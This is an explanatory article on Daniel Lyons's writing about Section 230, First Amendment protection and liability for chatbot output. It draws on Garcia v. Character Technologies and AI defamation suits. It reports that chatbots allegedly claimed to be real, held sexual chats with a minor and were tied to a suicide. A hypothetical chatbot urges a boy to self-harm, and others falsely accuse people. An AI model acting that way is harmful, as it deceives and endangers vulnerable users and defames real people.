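# Daniel Lyons on Section 230, Liability for Generative AI and Light-Touch Technology Regulation

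## Who Daniel Lyons is and the law he writes about

Daniel A. Lyons is an American law professor who writes about telecommunications, the internet and, more recently, generative AI. He teaches at Boston College Law School and is a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Much of his writing concerns who should be liable when online or AI-generated text causes harm. Section 230 and the First Amendment limit the possible answers. Under Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction. Lyons also writes about regulation more broadly, particularly how many rules a government should set in advance for a single technology.

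### Career and commentary

Lyons came to AI from telephone and broadband law. He is a professor, associate dean of academic affairs and Dean's Distinguished Scholar at Boston College Law School, which lists his courses as property, internet law, telecommunications law and administrative law, which governs what public agencies may do and how. Both his degrees are from Harvard. He clerked for Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and practised in Los Angeles at two large firms, Munger, Tolles & Olson and Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher. According to Boston College Law School Magazine's *Saying Yes to Reins on Net Neutrality*, he represented clients before California's utilities regulator and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable.

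He still appears before such bodies, now as an academic. He has testified to Congress and state legislatures and taken part in numerous FCC proceedings. The FCC cited his work twice in its 2017 order repealing its net neutrality rules, which had stopped broadband companies from blocking, slowing or speeding up particular content. He has also recorded commentary for the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers, on Supreme Court cases about telephone competition (2011), natural gas (2015) and automated phone calls (2021).

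AEI was founded in 1938. Its original purpose, reprinted in HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*, was to spread public understanding of the advantages of "free, competitive enterprise", and its scholars still argue for free enterprise. The AEI centre whose website carries Lyons's recent posts places itself in a "center-right tradition" on the American Enterprise Institute's *About Us* page. That description does not establish Lyons's own opinions. The first page of his 2021 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet*, carries a notice that AEI takes no institutional positions and that the views are the author's own.

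Most of his commentaries appear on AEIdeas, the AEI blog. The Federalist Society puts the number at over 250, on subjects from net neutrality to generative AI, though the count is probably Lyons's own, since the Society says such biographies usually come from the person described. The posts are closer to a specialist's newspaper columns than to law review articles. In about seven hundred words, Lyons defends one conclusion and gives each court case a sentence or two. He spreads larger arguments over several posts. In March 2026, for example, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) addressed only the question in its title. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) covered the consequences for lawsuits eight days later.

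These posts are good evidence of what Lyons concludes and which cases he relies on, but much weaker evidence that the cases support him, since seven hundred words leave little room for contrary decisions. Checking whether the cases support him requires reading the law itself.

### Section 230

The statute grew out of two libel suits. Libel is written defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Older law divided those who spread it into two groups. A newspaper that printed a libel was as liable as its author, while a newsstand or library was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was distributing. In *Section 230*, a survey for Congress's research service, Brannon and Holmes (2024) recount that a federal court in 1991 put the early online service CompuServe in the newsstand group because it exercised no editorial control over what it carried. Four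 years later a New York court put a rival, Prodigy, in the newspaper group. To keep its message boards decent, Prodigy ran screening software and had "Board Leaders" delete offensive messages, and the court took this as editorial control.

So a company that moderated its message boards ran a greater legal risk than one that didn't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends Section 230, calls this the "moderator's dilemma". Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the provision that became Section 230 to remove that dilemma.

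The key sentence of Section 230, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Courts read "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include Google, Facebook, Amazon and even a public library with computers. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

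If a user of a social media site falsely writes that a named dentist operates drunk, the dentist can sue the user. If she sues the site instead, her claim fails under (c)(1) because the site is an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the post, and the information came from someone else. Lyons told Congress in 2021 that the victim of a libel on Facebook can sue the person who posted it, but not Facebook "just for carrying it".

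Now suppose the site adds its own notice under the post, saying that the dentist has lost her licence, which is also false. Because the site wrote the notice, the answer to the last question is now no, and Section 230 does not stop her from suing the site over it. She still cannot sue the site over the post. Brannon and Holmes use a site's own label on a user's post to make the same point. Protection depends on the particular piece of content, so a company can be protected for one sentence but not the next.

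The outcome then depends on who counts as an information content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines the term as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Because of the words "in part", two parties can be responsible for the same content, so a user's involvement does not automatically protect the service. "Developing" also seems to cover more than writing.

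The leading case on these words is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com required users to answer questions about the sex, sexual orientation and family status of the people they would live with, and displayed the answers in their profiles. Housing agencies sued because federal law forbids housing advertisements that state such preferences. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for this content, because the site had helped to develop it by requiring the answers. The site kept its protection for an open "Additional Comments" box, where users wrote whatever they liked. The case established the material contribution test, under which a service loses protection for content if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Displaying the content or sorting it by neutral criteria is not enough. Courts have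 rarely found a material contribution since.

On the usual reading, knowing about a harmful post does not make a platform liable either. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received many threats and told America Online, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. He argued that because the company now knew about the problem, it was liable as a newsstand would be. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, and most other appeals courts have followed it, though Brannon and Holmes see signs of a retreat in some recent decisions. The Supreme Court took up Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* but disposed of the case in 2023 without interpreting the statute.

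Section 230 is useful in practice largely because it lets a judge dismiss a case early, before the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. The Cato Institute, drawing on a 2019 report by a group that supports start-ups, estimates that an early motion to dismiss costs roughly $15,000 to $40,000, while a suit that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. For a small company, that difference may matter more than its chances of winning at trial.

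Section 230 is no defence to a federal criminal charge or an intellectual property claim, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex trafficking cases. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it preempts inconsistent ones, meaning that federal law displaces them. A service that cannot use Section 230 can still win its case, because the dentist must prove that the notice was false and that it harmed her, along with everything else defamation law requires.

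### The First Amendment in three steps

Section 230 is a statute, so Congress could repeal it. The First Amendment would still apply, but Brannon and Holmes think it would probably protect online services less than Section 230 does now. Courts applying Section 230 look at where the content came from, whereas a First Amendment defence depends on whether the content is speech, what kind of speech it is, and how the law in question affects it.

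The First Amendment mainly restrains government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains. A company that deletes a post does not violate it. But the Amendment can still determine the outcome of a lawsuit between private parties, because a court uses state power when it orders someone to pay damages for speech.

The first step in a First Amendment analysis is to decide whether the case involves speech. The threshold is low. Recipes and instruction manuals qualify, as Lyons points out, and so do violent video games and computer code. Even conduct without words, such as burning a flag or wearing an armband, can qualify if it conveys a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. If the case involves no speech, the First Amendment does not apply and ordinary law does.

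If there is speech, the next step is to see whether it belongs to one of the few categories that government may restrict because of what they say. The main ones for present purposes are these:

- defamation, as in the dentist's case, where the plaintiff must normally also show that the speaker was at fault;
- incitement, meaning speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it;
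- true threats, in which the speaker conveys a serious intention to commit violence;
- obscenity, a narrow class of sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* adds fraud, fighting words and speech that forms part of a crime. The categories are narrower than their names suggest. Advocating violence in general terms is not incitement, and much pornography is not obscene. Speech that is cruel, dangerous or plainly wrong may fit none of them, in which case the Constitution protects it.

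A speaker whose speech is protected can still lose, because the court then moves to the last step and chooses a level of scrutiny, which is how good a justification it will demand for the restriction. The choice depends on whether the rule is content-based. A city's ban on leaflets about abortion is content-based, because a police officer must read a leaflet to know whether it breaks the law. A ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night also burdens speech, but it is content-neutral because nobody has to listen to the words to enforce it.

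Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Few rules survive this test. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two bans on sending or displaying "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors online, which Congress had passed in the same act as Section 230. Content-neutral rules that burden speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest, narrow tailoring and other adequate ways for people to communicate. Governments can pass this test, as in *TikTok v. Garland*, where the Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless Chinese control of its American operations ended, because the government had a content-neutral interest in keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary.

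Lyons describes both tests in the second of his March 2026 posts, but his description is too brief on one point. He says "the plaintiff" must justify a content-neutral rule. That may fit a private damages suit, where the plaintiff asks the court to restrict speech, but when someone challenges a statute, the government bears the burden.

### Negligence and design defects

People who say an online service hurt them often avoid defamation and other speech torts and rely on two general theories of liability, negligence and design defect. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone the defendant owed that care. A design defect claim is a product liability claim that the harm came from a product's design rather than from a mistake in making one particular item.

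Both theories are attractive because they focus on what the company built rather than on what anybody said. Courts do not always accept that distinction. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit considered a negligence suit against MySpace on behalf of a girl who was sexually assaulted by a teenager she had met through the site. She said that the company should have had basic safety measures. The court thought this was another way of blaming MySpace for publishing the messages between them, and held that Section 230 barred the claim. The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in 2021, in a suit over a Snapchat "speed filter" that allegedly encouraged users to drive recklessly fast. It held that the claim did not treat Snapchat's maker as a publisher, because the company could have built a safer product without altering anything its users wrote.

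Brannon and Holmes report a rise in suits of this type against online services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot on both theories after her teenage son's suicide.

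## Section 230, from social media platforms to chatbots

Lyons developed his views on Section 230 in debates about social media, where a user had written the offending words and the only question was whether the platform should be liable for them. But no user writes a chatbot's responses. His writings on platforms are still relevant because courts have since tested their arguments, and one court has used two of those arguments against each other.

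### Recommendations and *Gonzalez v. Google*

In December 2021 Lyons asked a House subcommittee not to strip Section 230 protection from platforms' use of algorithms, as two pending bills would have done. His reasoning was largely economic. The internet has made information almost free to obtain, so people now spend their time finding the part they want. He calls this a filtering cost, and platforms compete to lower it through personalised recommendations. One of the bills, HR 5596, would have removed protection whenever such a recommendation materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. Lyons expected platforms to respond by sorting far less, even where sorting helps users.

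He also expected lawyers to stretch the bill's loose terms, as they had with a 1991 statute against automatic telephone diallers. Cases under that statute rose from 351 in 2010 to 4,638 in 2016 as plaintiffs applied it to calls and texts that Congress never had in mind. This is a fair warning about drafting. A tighter definition would address it, but would not resolve the concern about filtering costs.

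The legal argument came ten months later, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Gonzalez v. Google*. ISIS attackers had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube's algorithm had helped ISIS recruit by recommending its videos to receptive viewers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim.

In *Section 230 goes to the Supreme Court* (2022), an AEIdeas post that the Washington Examiner reprinted, Lyons thought the family should lose again. The plaintiffs accepted that Section 230 protects traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to display a post. Lyons replied that recommending a post is also an editorial decision, like a newspaper editor's choice of which story leads the front page and which goes at the back. He doubted that anyone could separate publishing from recommending, since even listing posts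 by date takes an algorithm. Because the statute protects users as well as companies, he also asked whether people might become liable for what they retweet.

The retweet point is the hardest to answer because it follows from the statute's words. The point about date order is weaker, because a line that is hard to draw in marginal cases can still separate a chronological list from a feed that a company builds from one viewer's browsing history.

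Lyons agreed "at least in part" with three conservative justices who had suggested that lower courts had read Section 230 more broadly than its text may allow. He did not specify which part he agreed with.

Lyons feared that the U.S. Supreme Court would start a "full-blown conflagration in internet law", but it left the statute alone. The justices first decided a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, holding unanimously that platforms had not aided and abetted terrorism by running services that ISIS could use like anybody else. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the Court then sent the Gonzalez complaint back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Taamneh*. It declined to say whether targeted recommendations fall outside Section 230, according to the Free Speech Center's *Gonzalez v. Google*. The outcome favored Google, as Lyons had argued it should, but because of antiterrorism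 law. The Court neither adopted nor rejected his reading of "publisher".

### Content moderation and the NetChoice cases

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited large platforms' ability to moderate users' posts and required them to explain removals. In *NetChoice v. Paxton*, Judge Andrew Oldham described the Texas law as a general ban on censoring speech "based on the viewpoint of its speaker". One theory behind such laws treats platforms as common carriers, businesses that, like telephone companies, must serve everyone. The law professor Richard Epstein explored that theory in the AEI report *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers?*, and Lyons responded to him in August 2022 in *Social media, common carriage, and the First Amendment*.

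Lyons sympathised with Epstein's concern about bias against conservatives, though he called the evidence of systemic bias unclear. His first objection was that platforms are not common carriers. He argued that market power does not determine who is a common carrier, since cable companies were exempt even though they often held exclusive franchises until 1992, while wireless companies were covered despite facing competition. He used a definition from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which a common carrier offers to serve the public indiscriminately. Social media companies reserve the right not to do so in their terms of service. This objection is weaker than it seems, because it would let any company opt out of common carriage by rewriting its terms.

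His constitutional objection is stronger. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Florida had argued that the newspaper dominated its market and that rivals could hardly enter it. The Court accepted much of this argument but still ruled for the newspaper. Lyons concluded that a platform's size does not take away its right of editorial control either. He did not claim that companies would use this right well, but he called private control over speech "the lesser of two evils". He cited the fairness doctrine, an old broadcasting rule on balanced coverage, as one that officials could use to reward allies and punish enemies.

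In *Elon Musk confronts the moderator's dilemma and holds a mirror to users* (November 2022), Lyons applied the same principle to Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk had promised free speech, but users and advertisers would leave a site that removed nothing, and each removal would invite the charge that he had become what he set out to replace. This dilemma differs from the legal one that Cox and Wyden set out to remove in 1996. Lyons recommended clear, consistent rules and more use of the tools that let people block or mute one another. He based Twitter's right to moderate on the First Amendment and did not mention Section 230. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote the statute, also trace platforms' right to moderate to the Constitution rather than to Section 230.

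Between those two posts, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law. Inside Privacy's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Texas Law Restricting Online Censorship* quotes the court as saying that platforms, unlike newspapers, "exercise virtually no editorial control or judgment" over what users share. Lyons responded with a post titled *On Texas social media law, it's the Fifth Circuit versus the First Amendment*. The Eleventh Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion and kept most of Florida's law on hold.

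The Supreme Court took both cases and threw out both judgments in July 2024. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law as a whole. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the justices held that neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. But the majority found it "necessary to say more" about content moderation, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) reports. Justice Elena Kagan relied on *Tornillo* and other cases in writing that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed.

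Lyons was therefore right on the central point, and the Fifth Circuit was wrong. But the Supreme Court did not adopt his full conclusion. It left open the status of feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. Lyons's economic defence of algorithms describes them in much the same way, as giving each user more of what that user wants. The more closely a feed fits that description, the harder it is to call it the company's own editorial statement.

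In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to develop the facts. In an AEI post, *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough*, Calvert (2024) thought that NetChoice might now face a longer and harder fight than the one it had won.

### *Anderson v. TikTok*

Section 230 may not cover a platform's recommendations if they are the platform's own speech, because the statute applies only to information that someone else provided. The Third Circuit reached that conclusion in August 2024.

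TikTok's algorithm filled ten-year-old Nylah Anderson's "For You Page" with videos, including one of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived part of it in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The judges reasoned that, after *Moody*, a feed that reflects a platform's editorial judgments is what Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) calls the platform's "first-party speech". TikTok's recommendation therefore counted as its own speech, even though a user had made the video. The court noted that the algorithm did not work from a user's online inputs alone, so the case did not raise the question that *Moody* had left open. It also suggested that a video Nylah had found by searching might be different.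 That distinction offers one way to draw the line that Lyons thought impossible.

In 2022, Lyons argued that Section 230 applied to video recommendations because recommending a video was publishing a user's content. He also argued that the First Amendment applied to curation because through it platforms "reveal their values, views, and community standards". In *Anderson*, the second proposition became the court's reason for rejecting the first.

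The two positions are consistent. An anthology's editor expresses a taste by choosing stories that other people wrote. Section 230's bar on treating a service as the publisher would protect little if a publisher's ordinary choices turned other people's information into the service's own. TechFreedom, a think tank that asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, objected that *Moody* never mentions Section 230 and that the justices in *Gonzalez* had considered the panel's reading and declined to adopt it. The first objection is good, but the second is weak because the Court in *Gonzalez* declined to adopt any reading at all.

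Product design offers a better basis for the same result. The privacy group EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* accepts the outcome because the claims concerned TikTok's own algorithm, which resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Snapchat's speed filter. Oddly, under the First Amendment reasoning, a company that calls its feed speech to defeat a law like the one in Texas gives the next injured plaintiff an argument against its Section 230 immunity. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, a law review article, therefore treats the decision as the possible start of a new moderator's dilemma.

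### Who provides a chatbot's words?

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised generative AI during the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, and that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Those four verbs come from Section 230's definitions, which include software that does those things. He continued, "And that is not protected," then said "Let's assume that's right" to set up a question about YouTube's recommendations. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* presented this assumption as his conclusion, though nothing a justice says at oral argument is law.

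Someone asks a chatbot whether the dentist from the earlier example is any good, and it falsely replies that the state took away her licence for operating drunk. She sues the developer for defamation. The developer probably runs an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim treats it as a publisher or speaker. Whether Section 230 protects the developer then depends on whether the sentence came from "another information content provider".

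The user is unlikely to count as the source of the unlawful content, because he supplied only a name and a question. Under the material contribution test, the unlawful part is the claim about the licence. If he had told the chatbot to write a review saying that she lost her licence for drunkenness, the accusation would have been his, and the developer could argue with some force that it had supplied only the prose.

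The people who wrote the training text are a better candidate if one of them actually made the accusation. A chatbot that finds a web page and repeats it resembles a search engine showing an extract. Often, though, nobody made the accusation, because a language model composes likely text and can attach a real name to somebody else's misconduct. A Munich court considered such a case in 2026, after the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results falsely tied two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, and it treated the summary as Google's own content. A German ruling is not precedent on an American statute, but the facts show how a false statement can reach a reader without any outside author.

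That leaves the developer, which selected the training data, tuned the model and set its limits. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* cites those choices in calling the company responsible "in significant measure" for what the model produces. But nobody at the company wrote the sentence or could have predicted it. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the other provider. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh on the problem with immunity for libellous output, which would leave the dentist with no recourse "against anyone".

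### The argument over protection

The day after Gorsuch's remark, Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, used the statute's text to argue against protection. He argued that a model that drafts an answer develops content at least "in part", whereas Twitter does not draft tweets for its users. He allowed that a company that used a model only to rank search results, or to highlight text within them, might keep its protection.

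Wyden and Cox agree, and say more flatly that generative AI applications "by definition, create content". Their opinion carries some weight, and Cox's carries more because he is a director of NetChoice, whose members would mostly gain from a broad reading of Section 230. But courts apply the words that Congress passed, and what two legislators say 27 years later is weak evidence of what the rest of Congress meant.

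Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She started from the material contribution test. Courts had protected Google's automatic extracts from web pages, and even its autocomplete suggestions, because both derived from what other people had written. She argued that ChatGPT likewise produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers entirely from third-party text. She compared it to the "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com. OpenAI would probably lose protection if it hard-coded an unlawful answer.

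Perault relied on the words "in part" in the statute, while Miers relied on the test that courts had developed to apply it. The difference hardly matters in the dentist's case, because the false claim about her licence came from the model and Section 230 would not protect it on either reading. The extracts and autocomplete suggestions, by contrast, repeated what other people had written or typed. Miers's argument is much stronger where the user asked for the libel. She came close to saying so in a reply to a reader beneath the article, where she wrote that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that the better argument is that the user's query creates the content.

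By January 2026 Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her mind. She told *Reason* that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that carry their developers' editorial framing, so the companies are at least partial creators of the output and fall outside Section 230. The reasoning resembles that of *Anderson*, in that output looks less like information from someone else when the developer's choices count as expression.

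Perault and Miers now also roughly agree on the remedy, an immunity designed for generative AI, which would require a new statute. Perault warned from the start that open-ended liability would make companies limit their products and would favour firms rich enough to pay lawyers. He proposed a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, during which researchers would study what models produce and what harm results. He has since become head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Miers finds it hard to justify liability where a company took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got round them.

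Lyons has no known position on whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. He is not known to have answered the question in any post, talk or interview since 2023, and his two March 2026 posts on chatbot liability do not mention the statute.

### Courts and Congress up to late 2026

No American appeals court appears to have settled the question either, but suits over false AI statements are moving forward. In July 2026 Google lost a bid to end a defamation case brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The order is not a finding of liability.

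Meanwhile, Section 230's protection may be losing value. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in litigation against social media companies that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. The difference mostly affects when a defendant can appeal if the trial judge refuses to dismiss the case. A defendant with immunity from suit can usually appeal at once, whereas one with an ordinary defence usually has to wait until the case is over. Trial judges can still dismiss cases early, so Mike Masnick of Techdirt goes too far when he argues that the ruling removes the part of the law that mattered because early dismissal was its main benefit. But a company that fails to get a case dismissed may now have to pay for discovery and a trial before an appeals court considers its defence, so Lyons's 2021 concern about litigation costs for start-ups applies directly.

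Platforms also invoke Section 230 after trial. In June 2026, Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity in claims and prosecutions "involving the use or provision of generative AI". Reason (2023) took the bill as an admission that existing law protects AI companies, since otherwise no one would need to amend it. That inference is weak, because legislators often write bills to remove a doubt. The bill's broad wording is a more serious problem. A platform that translates a user's post with generative AI arguably "uses" it, and might then lose protection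 for what the user said. Reason's 2026 article opposes a blanket exclusion on the related ground that users, developers and safeguards contribute differently from case to case, and courts can take account of that.

Other legislators have tried to repeal the whole statute. The political scientist Allison Stanger supported a bipartisan bill to end Section 230 on December 31, 2025, but the law remained in force after that date. A Senate draft from September 2026 would instead place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

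## The Character.AI lawsuit and whether chatbot output is protected speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first American court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech declined to decide the question, and the case then settled. In March 2026 Lyons argued that such output usually is speech, and that the mother who sued would probably have lost for that reason.

### The case and the 2025 ruling

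Character.AI is an app where people exchange messages with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was fourteen and the app was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted and withdrew from ordinary life. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media for his problems. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters, and took his own life.

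Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. Her claims included negligence, design defect, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Part of her complaint concerned what the characters had said about sex and suicide, and the rest concerned how the app worked. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate people, down to stuttering and the dots that appear while someone types. She also alleged that many characters insisted they were real.

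The company replied that the First Amendment barred every claim. It argued, in a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, that courts had long dismissed negligence and product liability suits over harmful speech, including suits over suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost all of the case go ahead.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, took Garcia's allegations as true, as a court must at that stage. She first held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But that right mattered only if the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was. The company had compared its characters to those in video games but, in her view, had not explained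 why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, the 2024 case on content moderation, in which Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its moderation to a language model.

Conway also treated the app as a product, but only for claims arising from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia herself.

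The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, calls Conway's constitutional analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) was also critical. Conway left the First Amendment question open, so Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstates the order when it counts it as a rejection of the company's argument. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the order to bring more suits but warned that early wins like this one might prove to be "false hope".

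### Why Lyons thinks output is speech

In his March 18 post, Lyons says that Conway "punted". He first argues that it takes little for something to count as speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court protected violent video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech because a person can understand and assess the information in it, even though its main purpose is to make a machine work. Under the *Spence* test, flag burning and armbands can qualify too. Lyons argues that if wordless conduct can be speech, it would be strange if words written in answer to a question were not.

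Lyons's summary of the *Spence* test leaves out its requirement that somebody intended to convey a message, which weakens his comparison with flags. A protester who burns a flag means something by it, but it isn't obvious that anybody means the particular sentence a chatbot produces. Lyons could answer that the intent requirement applies only to conduct, as Conway accepted. But then the flag cases have no bearing on words that nobody intended.

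He next argues that chatbot output doesn't need a human author to be protected speech. He names several possible authors, including the user who writes the prompt and the developer who chooses the training material and guardrails, but calls the search for one a "misguided side quest". Courts protect corporate speech, anonymous speech and fiction without tracing it to an identifiable person. In *Brown*, the game was protected speech even though the player's choices determined what happened on the screen.

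These examples don't fully support Lyons's argument. An anonymous pamphlet still has an author, employees write a corporation's advertisements, and people at a game studio wrote the characters' lines in the games at issue in *Brown*. A person chose the words in each case, whereas Barrett and Conway were troubled by the possibility of words that no person chose. Pointing to the developer's choices may answer their concern better than claiming that authorship is irrelevant.

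Lyons's argument is stronger when it rests on the listener's rights. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as a right to speak. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Supreme Court protected the advertising of prescription drug prices because the public had a right to know them, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* it protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. *Lamont* supports him best because the Court relied on the addressee's rights without deciding whether a foreign sender had any. Lyons applies this reasoning to a patient asking a chatbot about a diagnosis and a tenant asking about her legal rights, who would both be injured if the government restricted the answers.

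Sunstein (2024) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that although AI is not human, restrictions on it may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or listeners. Conway did not dispute listeners' rights either, but she required the company to show that users were receiving speech. The listener argument therefore supports Lyons's first step but can't replace it. Even so, the first step is probably right for most outputs, since a user who reads an explanation of eviction law learns the same thing whether or not a person wrote it.

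### From protection to liability

Eight days later, Lyons considered what this means for lawsuits. Defamation and other unprotected categories of speech remain unprotected when they come from a chatbot. For other speech, protection depends on whether the rule or legal claim is content-based. He expects courts to strike down laws against self-harm or pro-anorexia messages, and laws requiring chatbots to be viewpoint-neutral. Rules on privacy, disclosure or content-neutral age verification would more likely face intermediate scrutiny, and well-designed ones could survive it.

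Lyons's example of a law that survived a First Amendment challenge is *TikTok v. Garland*. The Court upheld the law because of the government's concern about data. The government had also argued that China could covertly manipulate what Americans saw, but the Court declined to endorse that argument, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted. Lyons had argued that the government's concern about manipulation was enough to make the law unconstitutional.

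Lyons uses *Snyder v. Phelps* as an example of a claim that fails. Protesters had picketed a military funeral with anti-gay signs, and the dead man's father sued them for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That tort isn't defined in terms of speech, but a court couldn't decide whether the protesters had behaved outrageously without considering what their signs said. The Supreme Court ruled for the protesters. Lyons takes the case to mean that strict scrutiny typically applies when a court can't decide a claim without referring to the content of the speech.

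Lyons admits that Garcia could cite *Corley* in reply. The court in that case treated code as speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law was aimed at what the program did, which was to defeat the copy protection on DVDs. Garcia could argue that she too was attacking the way a program functioned. Lyons thinks *Snyder* is closer because the harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said", so strict scrutiny would apply and her prospects would be "dim".

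Suppose a thirteen-year-old boy opens an account on a companion app that never asks his age. The chatbot tells him, falsely, that a named local dentist lost her licence for operating while drunk. Over the following weeks it encourages him to hurt himself, and he does. The dentist sues over the accusation. The boy's parents sue twice, once over the encouragement and once over the missing age check.

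The First Amendment does not bar the dentist's claim, because defamation is unprotected. She still has to show fault, and Lyons notes that it may be hard to say who the speaker was. A public figure would have a harder case because he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and perhaps no employee knew that the sentence existed. The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google offers a theory for meeting that standard, which Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

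The parents' claim that the chatbot encouraged self-harm would probably fail Lyons's test. Urging someone to hurt himself is not legally incitement, which concerns lawless action, and a judge would have to read the messages to know whether the company had done anything wrong. Protecting children from self-harm is surely a compelling interest, but the parents would also have to show that liability was the least restrictive way to pursue it.

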